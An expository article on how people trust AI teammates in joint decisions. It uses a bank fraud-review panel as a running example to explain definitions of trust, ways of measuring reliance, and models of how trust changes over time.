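# Trust between people and AI teammates in joint decisions

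## AI teammates, joint decisions and what trust means

A joint decision is a single decision that a group makes using input from several members. When the group includes at least one person and one AI system, the members' trust in one another helps determine whose input shapes the result. Psychologists, computer scientists and human–computer interaction researchers all study this kind of trust, but they do not always define it the same way.

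Suppose Ruth, Omar and an AI system form a panel that reviews payments for a bank. For each payment, all three say whether it is fraudulent, yes or no, and the panel has to return one verdict. The question has a correct answer, which an investigation can later reveal. A missed fraud loses money, and a false alarm blocks an honest customer.

When Ruth and Omar each lean towards no on a payment and the AI answers yes, the verdict depends on whether they read the AI's answer, whether it changes their minds and how the votes are weighted. If they never open the AI's answer, the verdict is no. If they read it and neither changes their mind, a simple majority still gives no, by two votes to one. If Ruth trusts the AI enough to change her mind, the same majority rule gives yes. If the bank gives the AI's vote more weight than both reviewers' votes combined, the verdict is yes even if neither reviewer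 changes their mind. Trust can affect each of these steps, though the voting weights usually depend on the trust of whoever designed the panel, who may not sit on it.

### When an AI counts as a teammate

If Ruth runs a fraud-scoring program whenever she feels like it, the program is a tool. If it gives her a recommendation and she alone decides, it is an adviser. The AI on the panel is a teammate in the sense that it contributes its own judgment to a shared task, in a role the others depend on. The same software could fill all three roles, depending on how people arrange the work. *Shaping a multidisciplinary understanding of team trust in human-AI teams* (Ulfert, Georganta and colleagues, 2024) similarly describes a human–AI team as one whose members share goals, have different roles and responsibilities, and depend on one another for their work and its outcomes.

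Researchers often use the label "AI teammate" loosely. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Hughes and Habli of 53 experiments on human–AI teaming. Nearly half of that literature studied what the reviewers call an assistant, where one person works with one AI, tasks are done in sequence, and the person always moves first. A finding about "AI teammates" may therefore come from an experiment in which nobody shared a decision with an AI, so it is worth checking the set-up before applying the result to a panel.

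Ten researchers addressed this confusion in a paper they presented in November 2026 at BritCHI, a conference in London. According to *Tool or Team-Mate*, a summary by RC Trust, a German research centre with two members among the co-authors, they separate what an AI system does, how people experience it, and what responsibilities it should have. The AI on the panel reads each file and votes, as a third reviewer would. Omar may still experience it as one more form to get through, while Ruth chats with it and thanks it. When a wrongly blocked customer complains, neither the AI's vote nor Ruth's fondness for it settles who has to answer for the verdict. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment, but its distinctions make clear that calling the AI a teammate because it votes doesn't imply that anyone sees it as a colleague, or shift any accountability to it.

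People's descriptions of an AI may not reliably reflect how they experience it. *Relational Dissonance in Human-AI Interactions* (Gulay, Picco and colleagues, 2025) is named for the gap between how people say they see a conversational agent and how they actually deal with it. Qadri and colleagues found that users' views of an AI were similarly unsettled in a real workplace. They studied an agent with its own account in the team's chats and documents, which more than 20 teams at a large technology company used over five months, and interviewed 17 users from 11 of those teams. The users had no existing idea of what the agent was, and each worked out its standing more or less alone. Many reactions concerned its freedom to act, which users thought it should earn gradually rather than have in full from the start. With 17 interviewees chosen for their range of opinions, the study can show that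 such reactions occur, but not how common they are.

An AI's role also affects what trusting it involves. *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human-AI team trust* (Tielman, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of three research workshops, suggests that trust in a mere tool may depend only on its performance, while a teammate-like role may call for something deeper. It contrasts a language model that summarises a paper with one that helps brainstorm hypotheses. In the panel example, the difference is more mechanical, because Ruth can inspect a tool's output and discard it, but an AI teammate's vote is counted whether or not she has inspected it.

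### Two definitions of trust

Most researchers start from a definition from the study of organisations. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. The trustor (the party who trusts) expects the trustee to do a particular thing that matters to the trustor, and is willing to depend on it even when unable to monitor or control the trustee.

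Vulnerability is central to this definition. If nothing of value depended on the AI's answers, Ruth would not need to trust it. But risk alone is not enough for trust. In an example from Mayer and colleagues, a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather, because the weather is not another party in a relationship. They had in mind a trustee whom the trustor sees as acting with a will of its own, which leaves room for the objection that people can rely on a machine but cannot trust it.

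In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See extended the idea to machines. They define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent may be a person or a piece of automation. They call trust an "attitude" rather than a "willingness" for a practical reason. In the model they borrow from social psychology, beliefs lead to attitudes, attitudes to intentions, and intentions to behaviour. Ruth believes that the AI caught most of last month's frauds, so she comes to trust it, intends to follow it on the next doubtful payment, and does. Other factors, such as her workload or her confidence in her own judgement, can also affect what she does, so a researcher who defines trust as the final behaviour ends up counting their effects as trust.

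Both definitions involve an expectation. Ruth trusts the AI to the extent that she expects it to do what the panel needs, in a situation where she could be harmed if it does not. Reliance is observable behaviour, such as following the AI's answer or leaving a batch of payments to it. Tielman and colleagues report that most accounts now distinguish trust from reliance in this way, although some still allow trust to be a behaviour.

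### What makes a member worth trusting

Trustworthiness is how far the trustee actually deserves trust for a given task. Earlier writers had proposed between one and ten characteristics that make a trustee trustworthy, and Mayer and colleagues reduced these to three.

- **Ability** is the set of skills that lets the trustee have an effect in some particular domain.
- **Benevolence** is the trustee's wish to do good to the trustor, apart from any profit in it.
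- **Integrity** is the trustee's adherence to principles that the trustor finds acceptable.

An employee looking for a mentor illustrates the model. A mentor with a good reputation and deep knowledge of the company, but no attachment to the employee, might reveal a weakness the employee had confessed if doing so served the company. A devoted mentor could accidentally wreck the employee's career by telling the wrong person. A shortfall in ability, benevolence or integrity can undermine trust, but each is a matter of degree, and the model does not specify how low any one can be before trust fails.

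Ability also varies with the task, so Mayer and colleagues hold that we should ask not only "Do you trust them?" but also "trust them to do what?" Omar may be good at spotting forged invoices but poor at spotting stolen cards. The AI's ability can also vary between tasks.

All three grounds are easy to apply to people. Omar shows benevolence when he warns Ruth about a slip before their manager finds it, and integrity when he holds large customers to the same standard as small ones. For machines, Lee and See match ability to performance, or what the automation does. They match integrity to process, or how the automation operates and whether its algorithms suit the situation. They match benevolence to purpose, which concerns why the designers built it and whether people are using it as intended. This last pairing is the loosest, because a colleague's benevolence is an attachment to Ruth, while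 a program's purpose is a fact about the people who made it. It still captures a real concern, since a vendor who earned a fee for every blocked payment could supply a very able AI whose purpose should worry the panel.

Ulfert and colleagues treat trustworthiness as an objective property, distinct from the trustor's subjective belief about it. Tielman and colleagues reply that it also depends on who is doing the trusting, since a trustee can be benevolent towards one person and indifferent to another. On a panel whose questions have correct answers, this disagreement matters little for judging ability, because the AI's share of correct answers on card payments is the same for Ruth as for Omar. It is harder to measure whether the AI serves both their interests.

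### How trust, trustworthiness and reliance come apart

On the panel, trustworthiness, trust and reliance can differ in several ways. For example, members may not trust a trustworthy AI, or may trust the AI without relying on it.

Ruth may trust the AI and still not rely on it. Suppose its report takes two minutes to load and she has forty payments left before her shift ends. Lee and See describe operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but don't, because they lack the time or because using it takes more effort than it saves. Ruth may also trust the AI a good deal but rely on her own judgment because she trusts that more.

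Omar may rely on the AI without trusting it. If the manager questions every reviewer who departs from the AI's answer, Omar has good reason to copy that answer whatever he thinks of the AI. From outside, this looks like confidence in the AI. Mayer and colleagues likewise point out that someone can cooperate with a colleague they distrust when a powerful boss would punish any betrayal, because the boss has removed the risk.

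Trustworthiness can change while the other two stay the same. If fraudsters change their methods and the AI starts missing a new type of forged invoice, its trustworthiness on invoices drops immediately. Ruth and Omar will go on as before until someone notices an error.

In Mayer and colleagues' model, the trustor weighs trust against the risk they see in the situation and acts only if trust is greater. With the same level of trust, Ruth could therefore follow the AI on a forty-pound card payment and overrule it on a transfer of four million.

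Low reliance on an AI can be reasonable, and high reliance can be justified without high trust. *Human-AI Teaming* (US National Academies, 2022) draws on work by Chiou and Lee to argue that people may do well to rely on an AI that performs a task worse than they would, if this frees their attention for something more important. Ruth might leave small card payments to a mediocre AI so that she can spend the morning on a suspected fraud ring. She would score poorly if she were judged only on whether she relied on the better decision-maker for each payment.

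### Overtrust, undertrust and calibrated trust

Trust is useful when it matches the trustee's trustworthiness for the task, and researchers call such trust calibrated. Overtrust is trust that exceeds trustworthiness, and it can lead people to use a system for tasks it performs badly. When trust falls short of trustworthiness, which is called undertrust, people neglect a system that could have helped them.

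Lee and See describe accidents and failures caused by both overtrust and undertrust. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost part of their benefit. On the panel, Ruth would be overtrusting the AI if she dropped a correct no because it answered yes, and undertrusting it if she kept a wrong no after it had given her the right answer.

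(Lee and See call the shortfall "distrust". Tielman and colleagues reserve that word for a belief that the trustee may act against the trustor's interests, which seems the more useful habit. If Omar has simply never seen the AI at work, a record of its results might be enough. If he suspects that the vendor has tilted it, good results may leave the suspicion where it was.)

A single overall level of trust can hide misplaced trust on particular tasks. Suppose the AI is strong on card payments and weak on invoices, and Ruth trusts it equally on both, at a level that fits its average record. Her trust looks calibrated over the whole caseload, but she overtrusts the AI on every invoice and undertrusts it on every card payment. Her trust lacks what Lee and See call specificity, the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function of the system or to its state at a particular time. They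 also describe resolution, which is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If the AI became much worse and Ruth's trust barely fell, her trust would have poor resolution.

Good calibration alone helps less than one might hope. The National Academies committee cites studies with conflicting results, some of which found that calibrated trust was not sufficient for better performance. One reason is that the person and the AI may have the same strengths and weaknesses. If Ruth and the AI misjudge the same payments, following the AI cannot correct her mistakes, however accurately she knows how reliable it is. Calibration also takes effort, and Tielman and colleagues leave open whether it is always worth a team's time. They also doubt whether it makes sense to compare a questionnaire score for trust with a figure for trustworthiness, as any direct check of calibration seems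 to require.

### Trust in a member, in a pair and in the team

Mayer and colleagues limited their model to one trustor and one trustee, with trust running in one direction, so it does not cover a panel of three. Ulfert and colleagues propose a framework in which trust can be placed in an individual member, a pair of members or the whole team. In this framework, both people and AI systems act as trustors, and the AI does so through computed estimates that researchers call artificial trust.

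In a panel of three, each member has six possible objects of trust. Ruth's are Omar, the AI, the team as a whole, and three pairs: herself with Omar, herself with the AI, and Omar with the AI. The last pair counts because the framework includes pairs to which the trustor does not belong. Three members with six objects each make eighteen relationships. The framework splits each of these into a belief about how trustworthy the object is and a belief about the trust relationship with it, making thirty-six beliefs in total.

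Nobody running a panel will want to track all thirty-six, but the levels pick out differences that a single question about "trust in the AI" would miss. Ruth may think well of Omar and of the AI but have little faith in them as a pair, because she has noticed that Omar looks at the AI's answer before he writes his own. She then learns hardly more from two yes votes than from one. Trust in the team can be higher or lower than trust in its members. Ruth might rate both colleagues as only fair but trust the panel, because they make mistakes on different payments and catch each other's errors. Or she might trust each of them but doubt the panel, because nobody reads anyone else's reasons near a deadline.

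Trust also spreads between the levels. In a hospital example from Ulfert and colleagues, a nurse who does not trust an AI team member may affect how much a doctor trusts it. The National Academies committee expects reputation and gossip to shape trust in AI teammates, perhaps more so as the systems gain autonomy. People outside the team can also influence trust. Tielman and colleagues ask whether anyone can separate trust in an AI from trust in the company that built it or the manager who brought it in. If Omar dislikes the manager who bought the system, his low opinion of it may have little to do with its answers.

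The levels can help someone in charge of a panel locate a problem. For example, retraining the AI will not help if Ruth's real complaint is that Omar copies it. The empirical support for the framework is thin. Ulfert and colleagues searched the psychology and computer science literature and found 186 articles, of which four met their criteria for addressing mutual or team trust in human–AI teams. Two of the four were experiments, and both measured trust by asking how a single human saw a teammate or the team. The framework's propositions are therefore extrapolations from research on human teams and on trust in machines, and still need testing. They also cover only the trust that forms when a team starts work, not how it changes as the members gain experience of one another.

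## Measuring how far people trust an AI teammate

Trust is an expectation, so researchers have to infer it rather than observe it directly. They ask people how much they trust the AI, watch what people do with its answers, or record signals such as heart rate and brain activity. These methods can give different results for the same person, so the bank should decide what it wants to know about its panel before it chooses a method.

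### Questionnaires

Some trust questionnaires are very short. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), an experiment on how people judge whether an AI's answers are true, used the Short Trust in Automation Scale. Participants rated three statements from 1 to 7: "I could trust the AI tool", "I was confident in the AI tool" and "The AI tool was reliable". A worker could fill it in at the end of a shift. Longer scales exist for particular settings. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) used a 14-item scale written for robots and gave it to participants at five points to follow how their trust changed.

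Researchers often measure trust in AI teammates by adapting scales for human colleagues, which cover more than performance. Georganta and Ulfert (2024) took items from two such scales in *My colleague is an AI! Trust differences between AI and human teammates*. The first, McAllister's 1995 scale, separates cognitive trust, which is confidence in a colleague's competence and reliability, from affective trust, which comes from emotional ties and care. For cognitive trust, people say whether, given their team members' track records, they "see no reason to doubt their competence". For affective trust, they say whether they can talk freely about difficulties at work and know that the others will want to listen. The second scale, published by Jarvenpaa and colleagues in 1998, measures perceived trustworthiness with items such as "Overall, my new team member is trustworthy".

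The affective items are hard to apply to an AI. Ruth might disagree that the AI will want to listen only because she thinks a program cannot want anything. Her score would drop, even though she might be as confident as ever in its fraud detection.

Whom the questions are about also matters. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) asked people to rate a human adviser, the AI that supported the adviser, and the two as a team, using the same three items each time. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) did the same for a technician and an AI assistant in a medical setting. In the second study, Cronbach's alpha, which measures how far people's answers to different items rise and fall together, was about 0.95 for each target, out of a maximum of 1. A high alpha does not show that the items measure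 trust, because answers to three questions that all measured how much people liked the technician would also rise and fall together.

Researchers can raise alpha by removing useful questions. Georganta and Ulfert dropped two reverse-scored items, on which agreement means less trust, because those items made the scale less consistent. But such items help identify people who tick "agree" for every item.

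A questionnaire at the end of a session also depends on memory. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) warns that such ratings may miss changes from moment to moment, so it reads them alongside behaviour. If Ruth gives the AI 6 out of 7 on Friday, the bank cannot tell whether she trusted it on Tuesday's invoices. The bank also cannot tell whether 6 is too high, because the rating doesn't measure how good the AI is.

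### Do people trust a teammate less if it is an AI?

Georganta and Ulfert used these scales in three experiments that compared AI and human teammates. In the first, they asked 127 people to imagine being on a five-member team planning an author's book tour. The participants then read that a new data analyst called Dawn was joining. Some read that Dawn was an AI and the rest that Dawn was a person, but everyone read the same description of Dawn's skills and record. On five-point scales, the AI scored lower on perceived trustworthiness (3.75 against 4.02) and on affective trust (3.58 against 4.02). Cognitive trust was almost identical, at 4.24 and 4.28.

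In the other two experiments in *Would you trust an AI team member?* (Georganta and Ulfert, 2024), people worked together. The first used 494 people in 247 pairs. In each pair, a designer and a software developer chose the features of a fitness app over text chat, and each held information that the other needed. In some pairs the researchers presented the developer as an AI, though a participant was playing the part. Developers in all the pairs practised writing in the same chatbot-like style. The experiment therefore mostly tests the effect of calling a teammate an AI, although the developers knew which part they were playing and may have written a little differently.

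The AI label lowered the designers' trust in their partner indirectly, by making the partner seem less trustworthy. This effect was small (about −0.13) and fragile, since the paper's raw correlation between the label and perceived trustworthiness was almost zero (0.01). In an exploratory comparison, cognitive trust was lower for the supposed AI (3.95 against 4.25), while affective trust did not differ significantly. The imagined team showed the reverse pattern. The pairs made equally good decisions whether or not they thought one of them was an AI.

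The last experiment added a marketing expert to each team and included 318 people in 106 teams of three. Georganta and Ulfert averaged the marketing expert's and designer's ratings of their trust in the team as well as in the developer. This time the label made no significant difference to either. Cognitive trust in the developer was 3.93 with the label and 3.95 without it.

The evidence doesn't establish that a second human makes an AI easier to trust, so a panel like Ruth and Omar's can't count on that effect. Nobody randomly assigned people to teams of two or three, the two experiments tested different outcomes, and a small effect could easily go undetected with 106 teams. In another laboratory experiment, *Unveiling Team Emergent States in the Age of Human-AI Teaming*, 67 pairs worked together before either a person or an AI joined as a third member. Cohesion and identification with the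 team were lower when the newcomer was an AI. Neither is a measure of trust, but the identification result differs from that of Georganta and Ulfert, who found no difference in their teams of three. Perhaps joining an established pair is harder than starting together, though the two studies differ in other ways too.

### Behaviour

The simplest behavioural measure is agreement, the share of a person's final answers that match the AI's. It is easy to collect but hard to interpret, because a person and an AI will often agree on an easy case, such as an obvious forgery, without either influencing the other.

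Switching is more informative. Ruth writes down her answer, sees the AI's, and then gives a final answer. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which she switches to the AI's answer. It excludes payments they agreed on from the start, but she has to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's.

Ruth can also delegate work to the AI, such as a batch of small card payments, and give up her chance to catch its mistakes. Or she can check the evidence behind an answer before she accepts it. Less checking suggests more trust, since Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness to depend on someone even without monitoring them. But Ruth may delegate because she has too much work, and Omar may check every answer because the bank requires it. Response times are also ambiguous, since a quick yes could come from confidence or boredom.

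People's trust ratings do not always match their behaviour. In the imagined team, Georganta and Ulfert also asked people how the team should handle two situations, and scored each choice by how much trust it showed. People who rated Dawn as more trustworthy were no more likely to choose the trusting options, and the correlations between trust ratings and choices were all slightly negative. But the scoring was rather loose. The researchers counted letting a supervisor hand out the tasks as low trust and deciding together as high trust, and people may prefer one or the other regardless of what they think of a new colleague.

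### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far a person moves towards the AI as well as whether they move at all. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose Ruth estimates that 40 payments in a batch are fraudulent. The AI estimates 70, and she changes her estimate to 55. She has moved 15 of the 30 payments between her first estimate and the AI's, so the weight is 15/30 = 0.5. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that she adopted it completely. The weight is negative if she moves away from the advice, and undefined if she and the AI start with the same number, because the formula then divides by zero.

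The formula for weight of advice does not include the true number of frauds. If an investigation later finds 72 frauds, Ruth's move from 40 to 55 will have cut her error from 32 to 17. If it finds 35, the same move will have raised her error from 5 to 20. Her weight of advice is 0.5 in both cases. A high weight of advice therefore shows that a person relied on the AI, but not whether they were wise to do so.

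Averages hide even more. Ruth could average 0.5 by going halfway every time, or by adopting half of the AI's estimates and ignoring the rest. In the second case, everything depends on which half she adopts. (Modellers can also fit a single weight on the AI's evidence to a person's whole series of answers, but that weight has the same limitation.)

### Appropriate reliance

To judge whether someone relies on an AI well, a researcher has to count right and wrong advice separately. Suppose Ruth gives a first answer to a yes-or-no question about each of 100 payments, then sees the AI's answers. They agree on 70 and disagree on 30. In each disagreement, exactly one of them is right. The AI is right on 20 of these payments and Ruth on 10. Omar reviews a different 100 payments and starts from the same numbers. The table shows what each does in the 30 disagreements.

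| | Switches to the AI's answer | Keeps own answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, person wrong at first | Good switch: Ruth 16, Omar 19 | Missed help: Ruth 4, Omar 1 |
| AI wrong, person right at first | Bad switch: Ruth 6, Omar 3 | Good refusal: Ruth 4, Omar 7 |

Both reviewers switch 22 times out of 30, a switch fraction of 73%. Both also end up agreeing with the AI on 92 of 100 payments, so they look equally trusting on either measure.

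Two measures from work by Schemmer and colleagues distinguish them. Relative AI reliance is the share of the top row in which the person switches, or 16/20 = 0.80 for Ruth and 19/20 = 0.95 for Omar. Relative self-reliance is the share of the bottom row in which the person does not switch, or 4/10 = 0.40 for Ruth and 7/10 = 0.70 for Omar. Judging someone requires both, because a reviewer who always switches scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second. For anyone who switches without regard to who is right, the two scores add up to 1 on average. Ruth's add up to 1.20 and Omar's to 1.65, so both can tell good advice from bad to some extent, but Omar is much better at it.

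The difference affects the final answers. Suppose the reviewer and the AI were both right in 65 of the 70 agreements and both wrong in the other 5. Each reviewer was then right on 75 payments at first, and the AI was right on 85. Ruth finishes with 85 correct, the same as if she had copied the AI every time. Omar finishes with 91, more than either he or the AI got right alone, which researchers call complementarity.

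Some studies use broader measures, counting every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance and every rejection of right advice as under-reliance, whatever the person first thought. These measures don't require a recorded first answer, but they count some mistakes as over-reliance that the person would have made anyway. By this count, Ruth over-relied on 11 of the AI's 15 wrong answers, or 73%, although she had reached 5 of those 11 by herself. A stricter formula divides the number of right answers she gave up by the number of initial disagreements, which gives 6/30, or 20%, so an over-reliance figure is hard to interpret without its formula.

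### What studies define and measure

Both formulas are in use partly because researchers have not agreed on terms. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of research published up to 2025, separates trust from reliance in the usual way but reports that some researchers call behaviour "demonstrated trust". The same switch by Ruth can therefore count as trust in one paper and as reliance in another. Appropriate reliance is a stricter standard than either, because the person has to tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference.

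From 729 search results, one literature review selected 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance objectively. Ten took what the review calls the traditional view, which looks at whether people accept right advice and reject wrong advice. Another ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, which accounts for the person's first answer. The other two examined "dominance", or whether the technology's influence on people helps or harms their decisions.

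The most common measure, used in 16 studies, was the accuracy of the final decision. Thirteen studies measured over-reliance, which is following bad advice, and only eight measured under-reliance, which is rejecting good advice. Nine studies also asked participants how much they trusted the AI. Raees and Papangelis conclude that these ratings do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately, since someone may report high trust in a system simply because it tends to agree with them.

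Because the review left out experiments that measured trust but not appropriate reliance, these counts can't show how trust research in general measures trust. The experiments also differ from the bank's situation. Twenty of the 22 used novices, seven used a simulated AI, and most treated each decision as a one-off, whereas Ruth and Omar will see the AI's answers thousands of times.

### A running score that combines ratings and behaviour

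People who work with an AI repeatedly would benefit from a trust score that updates as they go. *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) presents a chatbot testbed that keeps such a score, along with an estimate of the AI's trustworthiness, and compares the two at each step.

After each chatbot response, the person fills in a questionnaire, accepting or rejecting the response and rating their own confidence, how reliable the output seemed, how predictable it seemed, and how critical the task was. CRiDiT converts the choice into one "opinion" and the ratings into another. Each opinion divides a total of 1 between belief that the system is trustworthy, disbelief and uncertainty. CRiDiT then merges the two, giving the choice a weight of 0.845 and the ratings 0.155. The human trust score is the merged belief plus the merged uncertainty multiplied by a base rate. If belief is 0.6, uncertainty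 0.2 and the base rate 0.5, the score is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.7.

With those weights, the score mostly measures reliance. Suppose Omar accepts the AI's answers because his manager questions anyone who doesn't. His trust would be 0.9 based on his acceptances alone and 0.3 based on his ratings alone. If we simplify the merging to a weighted average, his score is about 0.81. He would appear to trust the AI, because the low ratings that could have warned the bank barely affect the score.

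The machine's score starts at 0.925, the underlying language model's result on MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark. In the study, a human observer recorded good and bad events during the session and judged how serious each one was. CRiDiT combined these into an updated score, using a rule meant to stop a lot of good evidence from outweighing a serious fault. The gap is the person's score minus the machine's. A gap above the threshold (0.06 for legal tasks, 0.07 for financial tasks and 0.08 for hiring) counts as over-trust, and a gap below the negative of that threshold counts as under-trust.

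Fifteen people used the system, for 144 steps in total. One person on the legal task began with a trust score of 0.658, and the gap between that score and the machine's (the person's minus the machine's) was −0.267. At the third step the observer introduced a flaw, and the machine's score fell to 0.730. The person's score rose to 0.876 at the next step, and the gap became +0.146. A second flaw lowered the machine's score to 0.492 and widened the gap to +0.384. The person's score fell only after the second flaw, to 0.650. Part of that delay occurs because CRiDiT updates the machine's score before the person sees the flawed response and the person's score afterwards.

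Ding and colleagues acknowledge the weaknesses. All 15 sessions were classed as starting in under-trust because the benchmark score was higher than any participant's questionnaire score. Yet participants reported a fairly strong intention to trust the chatbot, averaging about 5 out of 7. A benchmark of general knowledge is weak evidence of how well a model will classify legal documents. The observer's judgements are not a firm standard either, since they did not measure the quality of the output.

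Ding and colleagues set the lowest threshold for legal tasks, where they considered the risk highest, so that the system would react most readily there. But the gap crossed the threshold least often on those tasks, because the gaps were smaller. Overall, the gap was outside the threshold on 103 of the 144 steps.

Tielman and colleagues raised a more basic doubt about comparing a trust score with a figure for trustworthiness. CRiDiT puts both on a scale from 0 to 1, but nobody has shown that 0.7 for trust is equivalent to 0.7 for trustworthiness. The bank is in a better position because it can eventually learn whether a payment was fraudulent and compare that with what Ruth did, without subtracting one constructed score from another.

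### Signals from the body and brain

Researchers can record heart rate, skin conductance, eye movements and brain activity continuously, without interrupting anyone, but none of these measures is specific to trust. Heart rate reflects stress, as Ding and colleagues point out, so a large payment or an approaching deadline could raise Ruth's as easily as doubts about the AI could.

*The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026) used brain signals for a different purpose. In virtual reality, 17 people looked down from a drone at a dim landscape and decided whether each object they passed was a target. An AI marked each object red if it judged it a target and blue if not. One version of the AI answered instantly and was right 78% of the time, while the other took 0.9 to 1.6 seconds and was right 90% of the time.

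With the fast version, people were correct on 87.1% of objects when the AI was right and 50.2% when it was wrong. With the slow version, they were correct on 90.3% and 61.1%. Baker and colleagues attribute the difference between versions to timing, arguing that a slower AI gives people a chance to form their own view first. That is plausible, but the experiment cannot isolate the effect of speed because the two versions also differed in reliability.

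As people made their decisions, electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity (EEG), and software used these recordings to predict whether each person had seen a target. When the fast AI misled people, the software was right about 70% of the time, compared with 50.2% for the people themselves. Some people seem to have registered the correct answer but pressed the button that matched the AI's.

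Baker and colleagues then simulated teams by combining the recordings. When the fast AI gave wrong answers, teams of eight were right 74.2% of the time using only people's responses, weighted by speed, and 81.8% with the brain signals added. With the slow AI, adding the signals raised the accuracy of teams of four from 85.9% to 92.8%, while teams of eight got everything right without them. The team members never worked together, and the millions of simulated decisions all come from the same 17 people. The software also selected the time windows in which it could read each person's brain signals best, which may make the results look better than they should.

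The study offers a possible substitute for a missing first answer, though it doesn't measure how much anyone trusted the AI. If the AI's verdict appears at the same moment as the evidence, the person gives no earlier answer to compare with the final one, but a brain signal might show what they would have said. On the panel, a much easier way to find out is to hide the AI's answer until Ruth has typed hers.

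### What a panel should record

A bank that runs a panel every day can collect better evidence than most experiments. For each payment, it should store the reviewer's first answer, the AI's answer, the reviewer's final answer and, once known, the correct answer. These are enough to fill in the two-by-two table for each reviewer. The bank should keep separate tables for card payments and invoices, since a reviewer may be good at spotting the AI's mistakes on one and poor on the other.

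The tables need many payments. Ruth kept her own answer in only 4 of the 10 cases in which the AI was wrong and she was right. With so few cases, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.7, so it would be unfair to rank her below Omar based on one batch. The bank also needs to investigate a random sample of approved payments, because if it investigates only the payments that the panel blocks, it will rarely learn about the frauds that everyone missed.

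A short monthly questionnaire is still worthwhile, with the same three items about the AI, the other reviewer and the panel as a whole. Asking at regular intervals also gives the bank data for modelling how trust changes. The bank should keep the ratings separate from the behavioural data, rather than merging them as CRiDiT does, because mismatches between the two are informative. If Omar rates the AI poorly but nearly always switches to its answer, the bank should ask him whether he feels free to disagree. If Ruth rates it highly but rarely switches, even when it is right, she may trust her own judgement more or not have time to read its report. Records of how often she opens the report and how long it takes to load would help the bank tell which.

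## Modelling how trust grows, falls and recovers

Suppose Ruth and Omar both rate the AI 5 out of 7 at the end of March. Ruth has raised her rating from 3 in January, while Omar started at 7 and has lowered his after each mistake. By April they may be treating the AI's answers quite differently, and the bank could not have predicted this from the March ratings alone. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, call relying on ratings from a single moment the "snapshot" view of trust. Asking more often helps, but people do not always have time to answer. A model of how trust changes can estimate it between ratings, using events that the bank already records.

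### The Beta model

Guo and Yang's model keeps two running totals for each person, a for good experiences with the AI and b for bad ones. Trust is the good share of the total:

trust = a / (a + b)

Each success adds a fixed amount to a, and each failure adds a fixed amount to b. The name comes from the Beta distribution, a family of probability curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on a and b. The formula gives the curve's average, and the curve narrows as a and b grow.

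The starting totals stand for what the person expects before seeing the AI work. Suppose Ruth starts at a = 2 and b = 2, as though she had already seen two successes and two failures. Her trust is 2/4, or 0.50. The AI then gets eight payments right and two wrong. If each failure counts once, a rises to 10 and b to 4, and her trust is 10/14, about 0.71. If each failure counts three times, b rises to 8, and her trust is 10/18, about 0.56.

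Early events move trust most. With failures weighted triple, a failure on the first payment would have lowered Ruth's trust from 0.50 to 2/7, or 0.29. After the ten payments, one more failure lowers it only from 0.56 to 10/21, or 0.48, and the AI then needs four correct answers in a row to bring it back to 0.56.

If the AI's reliability never changes, trust eventually settles. For an AI that is right 80% of the time, it settles at 0.80 with equal weights, but at 0.8/(0.8 + 3 × 0.2), or about 0.57, with the triple weight. However long Ruth works with the AI, she never gets much beyond the 0.56 she reached after ten payments. If her trust is meant to be an estimate of how often the AI is right, she will undertrust it permanently. (A missed fraud may well cost more than a correct answer saves, but the bank can allow for that when it decides what to do with an answer, without distorting the estimate.)

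The model gives old results as much weight as new ones. Suppose Ruth has seen 80 successes and 20 failures, each counting once, so that her trust is 82/104, or 0.79. Fraudsters then change their methods, and the AI gets five of the next ten payments wrong. Her trust falls only to 87/114, or 0.76. Guo and Yang assume that reliability is constant, that each result is simply right or wrong, and that the person learns it immediately. The bank's panel violates all of these assumptions fairly often, since vendors update their systems and an investigation can take weeks.

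Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who steered simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' photographs. An automatic detector, right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, alerted them to possible threats, and they rated their trust after each of 100 trials. To predict one person's ratings, the model used data from the other 38, that person's first ten ratings, and every tenth rating after that. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models. The comparison is a little unfair because Guo and Yang removed the older models' inputs about people's behaviour. The new model also still needs people to rate their trust from time to time, and its error rose to 0.085 when it received a rating only every 25 trials.

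### Do failures count for more?

Trust can fall further after a failure than it rises after a success, even when both have the same weight. At a = 10 and b = 4, one more success raises Ruth's trust by about 0.02, and one more failure lowers it by about 0.05, because her trust is already high and has more room to fall than to rise. A bigger drop after failures in an experiment therefore doesn't show that people give failures extra weight, and researchers have to fit the weights to find out whether they do.

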